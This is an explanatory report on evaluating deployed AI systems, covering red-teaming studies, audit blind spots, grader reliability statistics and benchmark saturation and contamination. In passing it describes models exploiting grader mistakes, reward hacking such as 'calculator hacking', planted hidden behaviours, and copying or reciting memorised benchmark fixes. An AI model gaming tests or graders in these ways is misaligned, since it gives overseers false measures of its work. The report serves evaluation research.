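Deployed AI systems can fail in many ways. Vadlamani and colleagues use six categories from NIST, the US standards agency: whether the system does its job, whether its infrastructure works, how people use and trust its answers, safety and security, compliance with the law, and effects on society. A test suite can measure fairly easily whether answers are correct, but Vadlamani and colleagues know of no good benchmarks for how people interact with AI.

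Audits can be narrow too. New York City's hiring audits check for differences by sex, race and ethnicity but not disability. According to the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025), Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that advocates who asked why were told disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. An auditor who only follows such a rule will cover no more kinds of failure than a program running the same checks would.

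The most direct comparison of people and software comes from Crucible, a website where people try to defeat the protections of AI systems in set challenges. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. Working by hand was sometimes faster on challenges that needed a creative idea.

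The gap probably overstates the benefit of automation. Users chose their own method, and those who can write an attack program may be more skilled. The researchers also treated any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with 10 or fewer as manual, so someone who gave up after five tries counted as a manual failure. Every challenge also had a preset goal, so the study shows that software is good at finding a way to cause a known kind of failure, but it can't show whether people or software would notice a new kind.

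A NIST pilot compared different ways of testing the same products. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe how five organisations submitted seven applications for testing with fixed prompts, by people trying to break them, and by people using them normally. NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications, where 10 is the highest risk:

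| Application's task | Fixed prompts | People trying to break it | People using it normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a trip | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Discuss a TV series without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Plan a meal | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each approach found the most risk in one of the three applications. Fixed prompts revealed almost no problems in the trip planner, and conversations with ordinary users didn't show how badly the meal planner handled some requests. The fixed tests had only three to eight prompts per task, and the meal prompts included difficult requests, such as burgers for someone with coeliac disease. Human annotators judged the conversations in all three approaches, so the pilot compares ways of choosing what to ask but doesn't compare human judgement with automated grading.

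Gaikwad argues that studies in which software beats people measure only how well each searches an existing list of harms. A program that searches the list more thoroughly still won't find harms missing from it, which people with different experience are more likely to notice. Gaikwad's example comes from cryptography, where researchers who knew subjects the field had treated as irrelevant found that an attacker could work out a secret key from how long an operation took. Gaikwad also cites UbuntuGuard, a test based on questions from 155 African experts, which showed that English-centred benchmarks overstate how safe models are in other languages.

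The distinction is useful, but automated testing can sometimes find behaviours that nobody listed in advance. Williams and colleagues report that their automated search of simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, although nobody was tracking it at the time. However, this is only one fairly common behaviour, and they knew about it when they ran the search. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an AI investigator on 56 models in which they had planted hidden behaviours. Its success varied greatly with the training method they used to plant the behaviours, so a failure to find anything would be hard to interpret.

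For now, software is clearly better than people at searching for known kinds of failure. People are probably still better at recognising new ones, especially people whose language or work differs from the developers', but there is much less evidence for this. Gaikwad accepts that the argument would fail if software with an English-centred list found harms specific to other cultures as often as people from those cultures do.

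### How an accurate audit can mislead

An automated test can run only on a system that the tester knows about and can reach. It can't reveal who approved a release, or whether the company has a riskier model that it uses only internally. Auditors can investigate such things, but Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. These evaluators concentrated on what models can do and how they tend to behave, and paid much less attention to how companies manage risk.

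Brundage and colleagues describe four forms of abstraction error, in which an audit is right about one part of a company and wrong about its overall risk:

| Error | What the auditors correctly find | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Portfolio blindness | The company's best-known product has good controls | An internal tool with wider permissions is much riskier |
| Configuration drift | The product is safe with the settings they tested | The company later relaxes a filter or gives the same model a new tool |
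| Safe parts, unsafe whole | The model refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat | The same model does harm as part of an agent that carries out a long series of actions |
| Boundary mismatch | The public service has strong security | Weak security elsewhere lets a thief copy the model and run it without the company's filters |

Automated tests can do more to prevent configuration drift than any other error, which is partly why Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring. But the tests have to run on the service that users reach, as Anthropic learned from its routing error. Testing the complete product also helps find problems that arise when safe parts are combined, if the test includes realistic tools and long tasks.

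More testing of the public product does not reduce portfolio blindness or boundary mismatch. To avoid portfolio blindness, auditors need a full list of the company's models and who uses them, and a way to check that the list is complete. To address boundary mismatch, an audit needs people who can examine the company's internal security. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already stolen AI research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

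Few audits can examine everything, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state their assumptions, including any they rely on to apply their findings to the whole company. For example, an auditor who tested only a company's public chatbot would have to state that they assume staff don't use a version with fewer restrictions. A customer or regulator could then ask the company whether that is true.

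## How reliable automated graders and human reviewers are

A test can reach the right part of a product and still return the wrong verdict, whether software or a person does the grading.

### Exact checks, unit tests and model graders

The simplest grader compares an answer with a stored one. Such exact checks rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a right one that is written differently. In an example from *TinyV* (2025), the stored answer contains "+∞" where the model's answer has "∞". One maths checker in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) accepted almost no wrong answers but rejected 5% to 14% of the right ones, depending on the dataset.

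Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of grader errors. They report that exact checkers accepted only 35% to 58% of right answers to general science questions. Results also depend heavily on settings, as four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same correct rewrites.

Unit tests run a model's code on chosen inputs and check the results. They tend to accept wrong programs because they cover only the cases somebody thought of. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 code changes that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%). In one task, the code had to convert a database password to text before using it. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 changes without the conversion passed.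 Under the stronger tests, the leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

Some of those rejections may be mistakes, since stronger tests can be wrong too. Gupta and Joshi cite research on another benchmark in which only about half of the programs that extra tests rejected were faulty. Well-designed tests can do much better than the original SWE-bench ones. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), a check of 216 changes that passed the tests found only four that were wrong.

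The usual grader for free text is a language model that marks each criterion in a rubric, a written list, as met or not met. Model graders accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones, but Gupta and Joshi find that they lean towards accepting. On one set of maths problems, a model grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while an exact checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), however, three model graders were stricter than human experts about whether an answer met each criterion.

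A wrong stored answer or a badly written criterion will mislead any of these graders, and models can learn to exploit a grader's mistakes.

### How often graders agree with experts

Researchers usually test a model grader by having experts judge the same outputs. They then compare its agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with each other. Raw agreement can make a grader look better than it is. If two reviewers each pass 90% of answers at random, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them by luck. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

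kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

When chance agreement is 82%, observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.5.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover several kinds of professional work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals from 44 occupations to choose the better of two pieces of work, which took over an hour per comparison on average. *MKA* (2026) also used professional tasks, but with precise pass/fail criteria. *PRBench* (2025) covers law and finance, and *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) covers business cases. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) scored people's conversations for skill in resolving conflicts and managing projects. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared a grader with physicians on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations. It used macro F1,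 which weights the rarer and more common verdicts equally.

| Study | Measure | Grader with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MKA* | Agreement | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Agreement | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Scores within 10 points | 40% | 46.7% |
| *PRBench* | Kappa | about 0.60 for the two best graders | 0.59 |
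| *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* | Kappa | Similar to the experts | 0.45–0.64 |
| *MeditronFO* | Macro F1 | 0.698 | 0.672 |

In most of these studies, the grader agreed with an expert about as often as a second expert did. This is weak evidence that the grader is reliable when the experts themselves disagree. In GDPval, the grader agreed with experts nearly as often as they agreed with each other, within about five points. But experts disputed its verdicts a third of the time, so a single verdict is weak evidence about a piece of work. Precise criteria probably explain much of the higher agreement in MKA.

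The gap between automated graders and human reviewers is wider on subjective criteria. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the same five models and three people judged the same answers to questions about culture. Agreement between models and people reached 88% of the level of agreement among people on the quality of the answer, but only 58% and 66% on two subjective criteria.

An automated grader can distort an average score more than a group of human reviewers, even if it agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other. Harsh and lenient reviewers partly cancel out, while a single grader's bias affects every verdict. The business-case grader was 6.4 points more lenient than people on average. The GDPval grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed less with experts when it judged work by OpenAI's stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues cite evidence that models often favour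 their own answers.

Using several model graders helps less than it might seem, because they make similar mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the votes of nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made model graders agree more with each other, but not with people. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai bar examiners split between two reasonable ways to mark an essay on a point the rules didn't cover. The 26 model graders overwhelmingly chose the majority's way, so a panel of models would have hidden the disagreement among the experts.

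Scores from one grader are also hard to convert into another's. MeditronFO's grader scored one OpenAI model 6.4 points lower than OpenAI had on one part of HealthBench but higher on two others, so no single adjustment could make the two sets of scores comparable.

### Why experts disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 HealthBench cases in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. Very little of this came from some physicians being consistently strict or lenient, since the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts.

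Physicians disagreed 28.0% of the time when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% when there was genuine medical uncertainty and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. Clearer test cases should therefore reduce disagreement slightly, but these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest is unexplained.

Some disagreement between reviewers may be due to chance. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists re-examined borderline breast biopsies and repeated their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. An auditor's verdict on a borderline answer could be similarly unstable, so it makes sense to have two people review such answers independently.

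### Code that passes its tests but fails review

In a study published in March 2026, METR compared automated tests with human review and measured how inconsistent the reviewers were. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, from three open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models from 2024 and 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

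The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change (add it to the project) or ask for more work, and gave their main reason. METR didn't tell them who had written each change, and included 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had actually merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so a rejection was weak evidence that a change was bad. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68. For example, a model with 34% of its changes accepted would get a corrected score of 50%.

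On average, the test score was 34.9 percentage points above the merge rate before this correction and 24.2 points above it afterwards. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 57.6% of the issues, and that maintainers would have merged changes for about 22.7%, or 33.4% after correction. By that calculation, maintainers would have rejected about 61% of the changes that passed, or 42% after correction. METR describes the corrected share as roughly half.

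Some rejected changes failed to fix the problem, contained bugs, or broke something elsewhere in the project. Many worked but were badly written. For example, they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

The correction assumes that maintainers wrongly reject good AI changes as often as good human ones, which may not be true. The human changes were already part of the projects, so a maintainer could have recognised some of them. That would make 68% too high and the correction too small. METR also counted every change that failed the tests as one maintainers would reject. Its 31 failing changes support this fairly well, because the tests had wrongly rejected a valid fix on only one of the 27 issues involved, but METR did not choose those changes at random.

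The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a change after review. METR therefore does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and newer models may do better. The study's main lesson for someone monitoring a coding assistant is that an update could make the assistant's code much harder to maintain without changing its test score.

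### When most flags are wrong

Dividing by 0.68 corrects for good work that reviewers reject, but not for bad work that they accept. A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 corrects for both errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders.

Suppose a grader searches live traffic for failures. Let t be the true failure rate and f the share of outputs that the grader flags. It catches a share s of real failures and clears a share c of good outputs. Flags come from both real failures and good outputs, so

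f = t × s + (1 − t) × (1 − c).

Solving for t gives

t = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

If the grader flags 3% of outputs, catches 80% of real failures and clears 98% of good outputs, the true failure rate is

t = (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78 ≈ 1.3%.

Among 100,000 outputs, about 1,282 would be real failures, and the grader would flag 1,026 of them. It would also flag 2% of the 98,718 good outputs, or 1,974, so about two thirds of its 3,000 flags would be wrong.

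Grader errors also make regressions look smaller. Because the grader would flag 2% of outputs even if the product never failed, a doubling of the true failure rate would raise the share of flagged outputs only from 3% to 4%.

The corrected failure rate depends heavily on c, the share of good outputs that the grader clears. The true failure rate is zero if c is 97% and 2.5% if c is 99%. Measuring c to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 outputs that people have confirmed are good.

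The correction becomes unstable when its denominator, s + c − 1, is small. The denominator is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that the denominator can also differ between the models under test. On biology questions, one grader's denominator was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Applying the grader's error rates on one model's answers to both models can reverse a comparison, and in the biology test this produced a confident result in the wrong direction. A team comparing two versions of a product should therefore have people label some outputs from each version.

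### Correcting 100,000 verdicts with 500 human labels

Prediction-powered inference is a way to combine many machine verdicts with a small number of human ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average as follows:

estimate = machine average on all outputs + average of (human − machine) on the sample.

The second term measures how far the machine is off, using outputs that both have judged. Suppose a grader passes 89% of 100,000 answers, and people label a random 500 of them (the numbers are invented):

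| | Human passes | Human fails |
|---|---|---|
| Machine passes | 410 | 30 |
| Machine fails | 10 | 50 |

Of the 500 answers, humans failed 30 that the machine passed and passed 10 that the machine failed. The human pass rate is therefore (30 − 10)/500 = 4 percentage points lower than the machine's, so the estimate is 89% − 4% = 85%.

The 95% margin of error depends on how much the differences vary in the sample (a variance of 0.0784) and how much the machine verdicts vary overall (0.0979):

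1.96 × √(0.0784/500 + 0.0979/100,000) ≈ 2.5 percentage points.

The 500 human labels alone give 420/500 = 84%, with a margin of

1.96 × √(0.84 × 0.16/500) ≈ 3.2 percentage points.

Without the machine, people would have to label about 850 answers to reach the smaller margin. The machine verdicts alone give 89% with a margin of only 0.2 points, but that score is probably about four points too high. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against running statistical tests on such raw scores, even when the grader agrees closely with people. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

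A poor grader can make the basic method worse than human labels alone. At an 84% pass rate, this happens when the machine and the human disagree on more than about 13% of answers. This limit is much lower when failures are rare. The grader in the 3% example disagrees with the truth on only 2.2% of outputs, but with 500 human labels it would widen the margin of error from about 1.0 percentage point to 1.3. *PPI++* (2023) largely solves this problem by giving machine verdicts less weight when they are less informative, so the result is essentially never worse than the labels alone.

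As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests using a grader if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and rejecting it if the figure is below 0.2. The squared correlation is about 0.46 in the example with 500 labels and about 0.26 in the rare-failure example. Arawjo's software does not report results when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

### When the correction fails

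The basic method requires humans to label a random sample. If staff label only the conversations that users complain about, they will learn how the grader errs on those conversations, but it may err quite differently on others. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains that some variants allow unequal sampling if the analysis weights the labels correctly. A team could then check more of the flagged outputs, where rare failures are easier to find. The team also needs separate labels for tuning the grader. If it adjusts the rubric until the grader matches the 500 human labels, those labels will make the grader look more accurate than it is.

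Correcting a grader's average with old labels can hide a regression. In the example with 500 labels, the grader passes 97.6% of good answers and 37.5% of bad ones. Suppose the true pass rate later falls from 84% to 70%, while those two rates stay the same. The grader's average will be about 80%. Subtracting the four points by which it originally overstated the pass rate gives 76%, which hides nearly half of the drop. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen formula avoids this error, and here it gives the correct 70%. But the formula works only while the grader's error rates stay the same, and Fiedler's results suggest that a team shouldn't assume they will.

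Both methods also treat the human labels as correct. If its reviewers were as inconsistent as METR's maintainers, a team would need a way to settle disagreements before it could trust either correction.

Finally, a supplier may change the grader's model without notice, just as it may change the product's. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of outputs with human labels and regularly rescoring them with the current grader. Changes to the product can't affect these stored outputs, so a shift in their scores indicates that the grader has changed. In tests with two real grader changes, the method identified the grader as the source in all 60 runs with a new model version, and in 110 of 120 runs where a stricter prompt had distorted the main scores. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test after every new result, raised false alarms in 75% of runs where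 nothing had changed.

Li's method attributes the alarms to the grader when the stored outputs and the live scores both trigger one at about the same time. A team that gets this result still has to check the product, because a real regression may have started in the same week.

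## How test questions go out of date

A test suite can lose its value even if nobody edits it and the grader stays reliable. Users may start asking for different things, and the correct answers to its questions may change. Systems may improve until nearly all of them pass, or the questions may end up in a model's training data.

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Users ask for different things | Recent traffic has a different mix of topics or tasks from the suite | Add questions from recent traffic and give outdated ones less weight |
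| The correct answer changes | Several good systems start failing the same question, and a reviewer finds their answers correct | Correct the stored answer, and recheck it whenever its source changes |
| Systems reach the top of the scale (saturation) | The best systems' scores are too close to tell apart | Add harder questions, or more of them |
| Questions leak into training data (contamination) | Models recite stored answers, or do worse on new questions of equal difficulty | Use questions newer than the model, or keep them private |

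A team that mistakes one cause for another may choose a remedy that doesn't help. For example, in many coding tests a model has to fix a bug, but *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes how people now give coding agents longer tasks with vaguer instructions. New bugs would solve a contamination problem, but the test wouldn't resemble that work.

Outdated answers are easier to find if the team records the source of each one. GDS could then use the page updates that already reach GOV.UK Chat's search database to flag every stored answer that relies on an edited page.

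Coding tests can also require buggy behavior that a project has since fixed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example from a project called flipt, where an "is not one of" check once behaved exactly like "is one of". The project later fixed the check, but the benchmark still uses the older tests, so a correct program fails.

### Measuring saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks, which are test suites that developers share to compare models, in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). They call a benchmark saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems reachable. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that limit, the benchmark has stagnated, and the scores of better models may differ measurably again later.

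Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in that gap:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the gap,

saturation index = e^(−R²).

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. For 29 of the 60 benchmarks, it was at least 0.7, the study's threshold for a high value.

That count depends on an unusual way of calculating uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues treat each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 80% on 500 questions and the fifth-best scores 75%. With √500 ≈ 22 questions, the standard error is 12.5 points and the index is high, at 0.85. With all 500, the standard error is 2.6 points and the index is low, at 0.03. When the researchers tried both methods, the ranking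 of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are most saturated than of how many are saturated.

A benchmark's age and a small number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Private benchmarks were no less prone to saturation than public ones, but only four were private, so this is weak evidence against keeping questions private.

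### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

The SWE-bench family of coding tests has suffered from saturation, contamination and faulty questions. The original, from 2023, took its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before a programmer fixed it, then writes its own fix. Hidden tests check that the fix solves the problem and breaks nothing else. The descriptions and the human fixes are public, and AI developers often train models on open-source projects.

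OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a cleaner version of SWE-bench, in August 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500, but some problems remained. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined the tasks that a GPT-4 agent had solved. Some task descriptions or discussions contained the solution, and some wrong or incomplete fixes passed weak tests. Excluding these solutions lowered the agent's score on Verified from 22.4% to 10.0%.

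In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a good solution might not include. For example, one set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

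Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full benchmark. A system that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, so the best systems may have been close to an artificial ceiling. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, had earlier estimated an error rate of only 5–10% in *SWE-bench Verified*. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Contamination could raise a model's score above that ceiling. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software release that had introduced it. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of some tasks or their fixes. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details that included the line numbers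 of the fix.

A model's ability to recite some answers doesn't show how much of its score comes from memory. Chen, Yang and colleagues estimated this in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) by disguising the projects in the test. They reworded the problems, renamed files and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote some code without changing what it did. Four models' scores on Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, although the largest drop was for a model they tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused more of the decline than any other change.

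OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor from Scale AI. The public part of Pro has 731 tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI had found some contamination there too, but no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

The LessWrong post appeared the day after OpenAI's recommendation. Its author had checked 100 random tasks from Pro, with analysis by Claude, and urged developers not to switch. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the required feature.

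The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of this gain may come from better software around the models. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit CAIS, reports that GPT-5.4-mini scored 38.3% with one agent program and 50.7% with another. OpenAI then audited the benchmark and withdrew its recommendation of it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit's results.

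The audit began with an automated filter, which checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read nearby code, which helped them judge whether a programmer could reasonably work out a missing detail. A researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task. They formed their own views before looking at the automated analysis, and passed disagreements on for further review.

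| | Agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4% of 731) | 249 (34.1% of 731) |
| Tasks whose main fault was that the tests checked too little | about 30 (4.1%) | about 69 (9.4%) |

The reviewers looked for four kinds of defect. Overly strict tests require a particular way of writing the solution. Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce. Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Misleading prompts point to the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that specified one space when the hidden test required two.

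OpenAI gives an overlap of 74%, but this refers to the kinds of defect. Where the agent review had assigned a category, the engineers' judgements matched it in 74% of cases. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks that both reviews called broken. Since both lists come from the same 286 tasks, they must share at least

200 + 249 − 286 = 163 tasks.

The true number is probably closer to 200, because "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task.

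The engineers found more broken tasks and often gave a task several labels. OpenAI concludes that the agent review was conservative: it found the same broad problems but undercounted them. That is plausible, especially for lenient tests, although nobody independently established which verdicts were right. The results also don't cleanly compare software with people, because a researcher decided the agents' cases and software selected what the engineers saw.

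Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks, so the audit can't show how many broken tasks the filter missed. If engineers had checked a random sample of 60 unflagged tasks and found no faults, the rule of three would put the share of broken ones below about 5%.

The best system also scored 80.3%, which is surprisingly high for such a faulty test. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, and about 180 of those had a main fault other than lenient tests. Such faults tend to make correct solutions fail, and a system that failed all 180 tasks and solved everything else would score only 75%. Either the engineers counted some passable tasks as broken, or models met requirements they hadn't been given, perhaps by guessing well or remembering the fix. The Decoder reports that some models had copied the fix from the project's history, and that this is why the testing company Artificial Analysis had already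 dropped Pro in June.

### Linking old scores to new ones

When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with a newer test, DeepSWE, in its index of coding agents, the switch alone raised OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points, putting it ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Changing how a test is run can also change scores. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its setup for Verified and scores improved significantly, so it retested key models and hid the older results on its chart by default.

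Anchors make scores from two versions of a test comparable. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that anchors are usually questions that appear in both versions, or test-takers who take both. If the current product is still available, a team can run it on the old and new suites on the same day. If it scores 90% on the old suite and 78% on the new one, the new questions are harder for that product. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the team needs shared questions instead.

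Suppose a team replaces 200 of its 300 questions between January and June and keeps 100 as anchors (the numbers are invented):

| | 100 anchor questions | The other 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| January product, old suite | 80% | 90% |
| June product, new suite | 85% | 75% |

The score on the other questions fell by 15 points, but the anchors suggest that the product improved. A simple model from educational testing assumes that an improvement multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question. On the anchors, the odds rose from 80/20 = 4 to 85/15 ≈ 5.67, so the factor is

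5.67 / 4 ≈ 1.42.

The June product scored 75% on the new questions, which is odds of 75/25 = 3. The January product's odds on the same questions would have been about 3/1.42 = 2.1, or a score of about 68%, so the product improved by about 7 percentage points.

This shortcut works best when the questions within each set are about equally difficult. With only 100 anchors, a five-point rise could easily be chance, so a team would want several hundred. If the June model saw the anchors in training, its anchor score will be too high, and the calculation will exaggerate the improvement. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) links translated versions of a benchmark with anchors, which are the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varies least between languages. A team could similarly drop any anchor whose difficulty changes much more than the others'.

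### Questions that every system passes

A capability test compares systems, so a question that all of them pass doesn't help tell them apart. Suppose every system passes the same 300 of 500 questions, and two systems solve 100 and 120 of the remaining 200. They score 80% and 84% overall, but 50% and 60% on the harder questions alone. Removing the easy questions makes the difference easier to see and saves money.

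A regression suite instead checks that whatever worked before still works. A question that the product has passed on every run for a year is useful here because a failure would be so unexpected. SWE-bench uses the same idea within each task, where some of the hidden tests already pass before the fix and must still pass afterwards. Akhtar and colleagues accept that saturation can be good news when a valid test shows that models have mastered a task. The regression suite still needs some harder questions, because a product can get worse at difficult requests while passing all the easy ones.

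Contamination can make a regression suite less able to catch faults, even when nobody is comparing models. If GOV.UK Chat's model memorised a tax threshold during training, it might still give the right figure after the search component has stopped finding the page. A question about a recently changed figure would be more likely to expose the fault.

### Tests refreshed on a schedule

Some benchmarks replace their questions before most models can learn them. LiveBench, which covers subjects such as maths, coding and data analysis, replaces all its questions every six months and delays publishing the newest ones, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *LiveBench* page. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated way to collect new coding tasks. Software finds public code changes that fixed a reported problem, and a language model works out how to install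 each project. The software then confirms that the tests fail before the fix and pass after it. The leaderboard marks any result that includes tasks older than the model.

Automatic collection can introduce the same kinds of faults that OpenAI found in Pro. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a task's tests were sound, and it matched human labels only 67% of the time. Fresh batches can also be small. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* reports that the February 2026 batch had 57 tasks, on which the top six models scored between 60.9% and 65.3%. With so few tasks, the margin of error on each score is about 12 points. The project later used larger batches, including one of 110 tasks.

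There is fairly good evidence that refreshing test questions reduces contamination, but many of the most striking comparisons are weak. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), the same agent and model solved 43.20% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but only 19.25% of a set of newer tasks, which may simply have been harder. GSM1k allows a better comparison because researchers wrote its questions to match the difficulty of an existing school maths test. According to *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), some families of models scored up to 13% lower on GSM1k than on the original test.

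Chen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. Their disguise lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score on Verified from 46.8% to 35.6%. On 110 tasks newer than the model, the model scored 17.27% with or without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise removes an advantage from familiarity with the older tasks rather than making the work harder. However, 17.27% is only 19 tasks, so a drop of the same proportion as on Verified would have been four or five tasks, and chance could hide a drop that small.

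Leaked test questions may also be inflating scores less than they used to. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) identified tasks whose fixes had probably been in a model's training data. Removing these tasks lowered scores by 40% for models in 2023 and by 5% for models in 2025. They attribute the change to newer models generalising better, but the removed tasks could also have differed in difficulty from the ones they kept.

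Even if a model scores as well on new questions as on old ones, the old ones may have leaked. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) examines a coding benchmark on which models did worse on problems published after their training data ended. When another model reworded the problems without changing their solutions, the decline largely disappeared. Rewording may have made the old problems harder to recognise, so a team that checks only for such a decline could miss contamination.

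Refreshing a test suite also requires a steady supply of new material and people to maintain it. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) notes that many fields have no such supply. An assistant with live traffic has a constant source of new questions, but someone must still write and check the answers. A team could replace the oldest sixth of its suite each month, so that no question stays longer than six months and the rest serve as anchors.

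### Audit checklists age too

OpenAI added lenient tests and misleading prompts to its checklist of faults between its February audit and its audit of Pro. The February checklist had only overly strict tests, tests of unmentioned features, and a miscellaneous category for everything else. The February audit was also unlikely to find lenient tests, because they let bad solutions pass and the audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed. Auditors using the same method on Pro would probably have missed many of the 69 tasks in which engineers considered lenient tests the main fault.

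Rules for running a test can also go out of date. SWE-rebench used to stop an agent after 80 steps to guard against endless loops. It removed the limit in February 2026 because newer models rarely got stuck and the limit was only restricting them.

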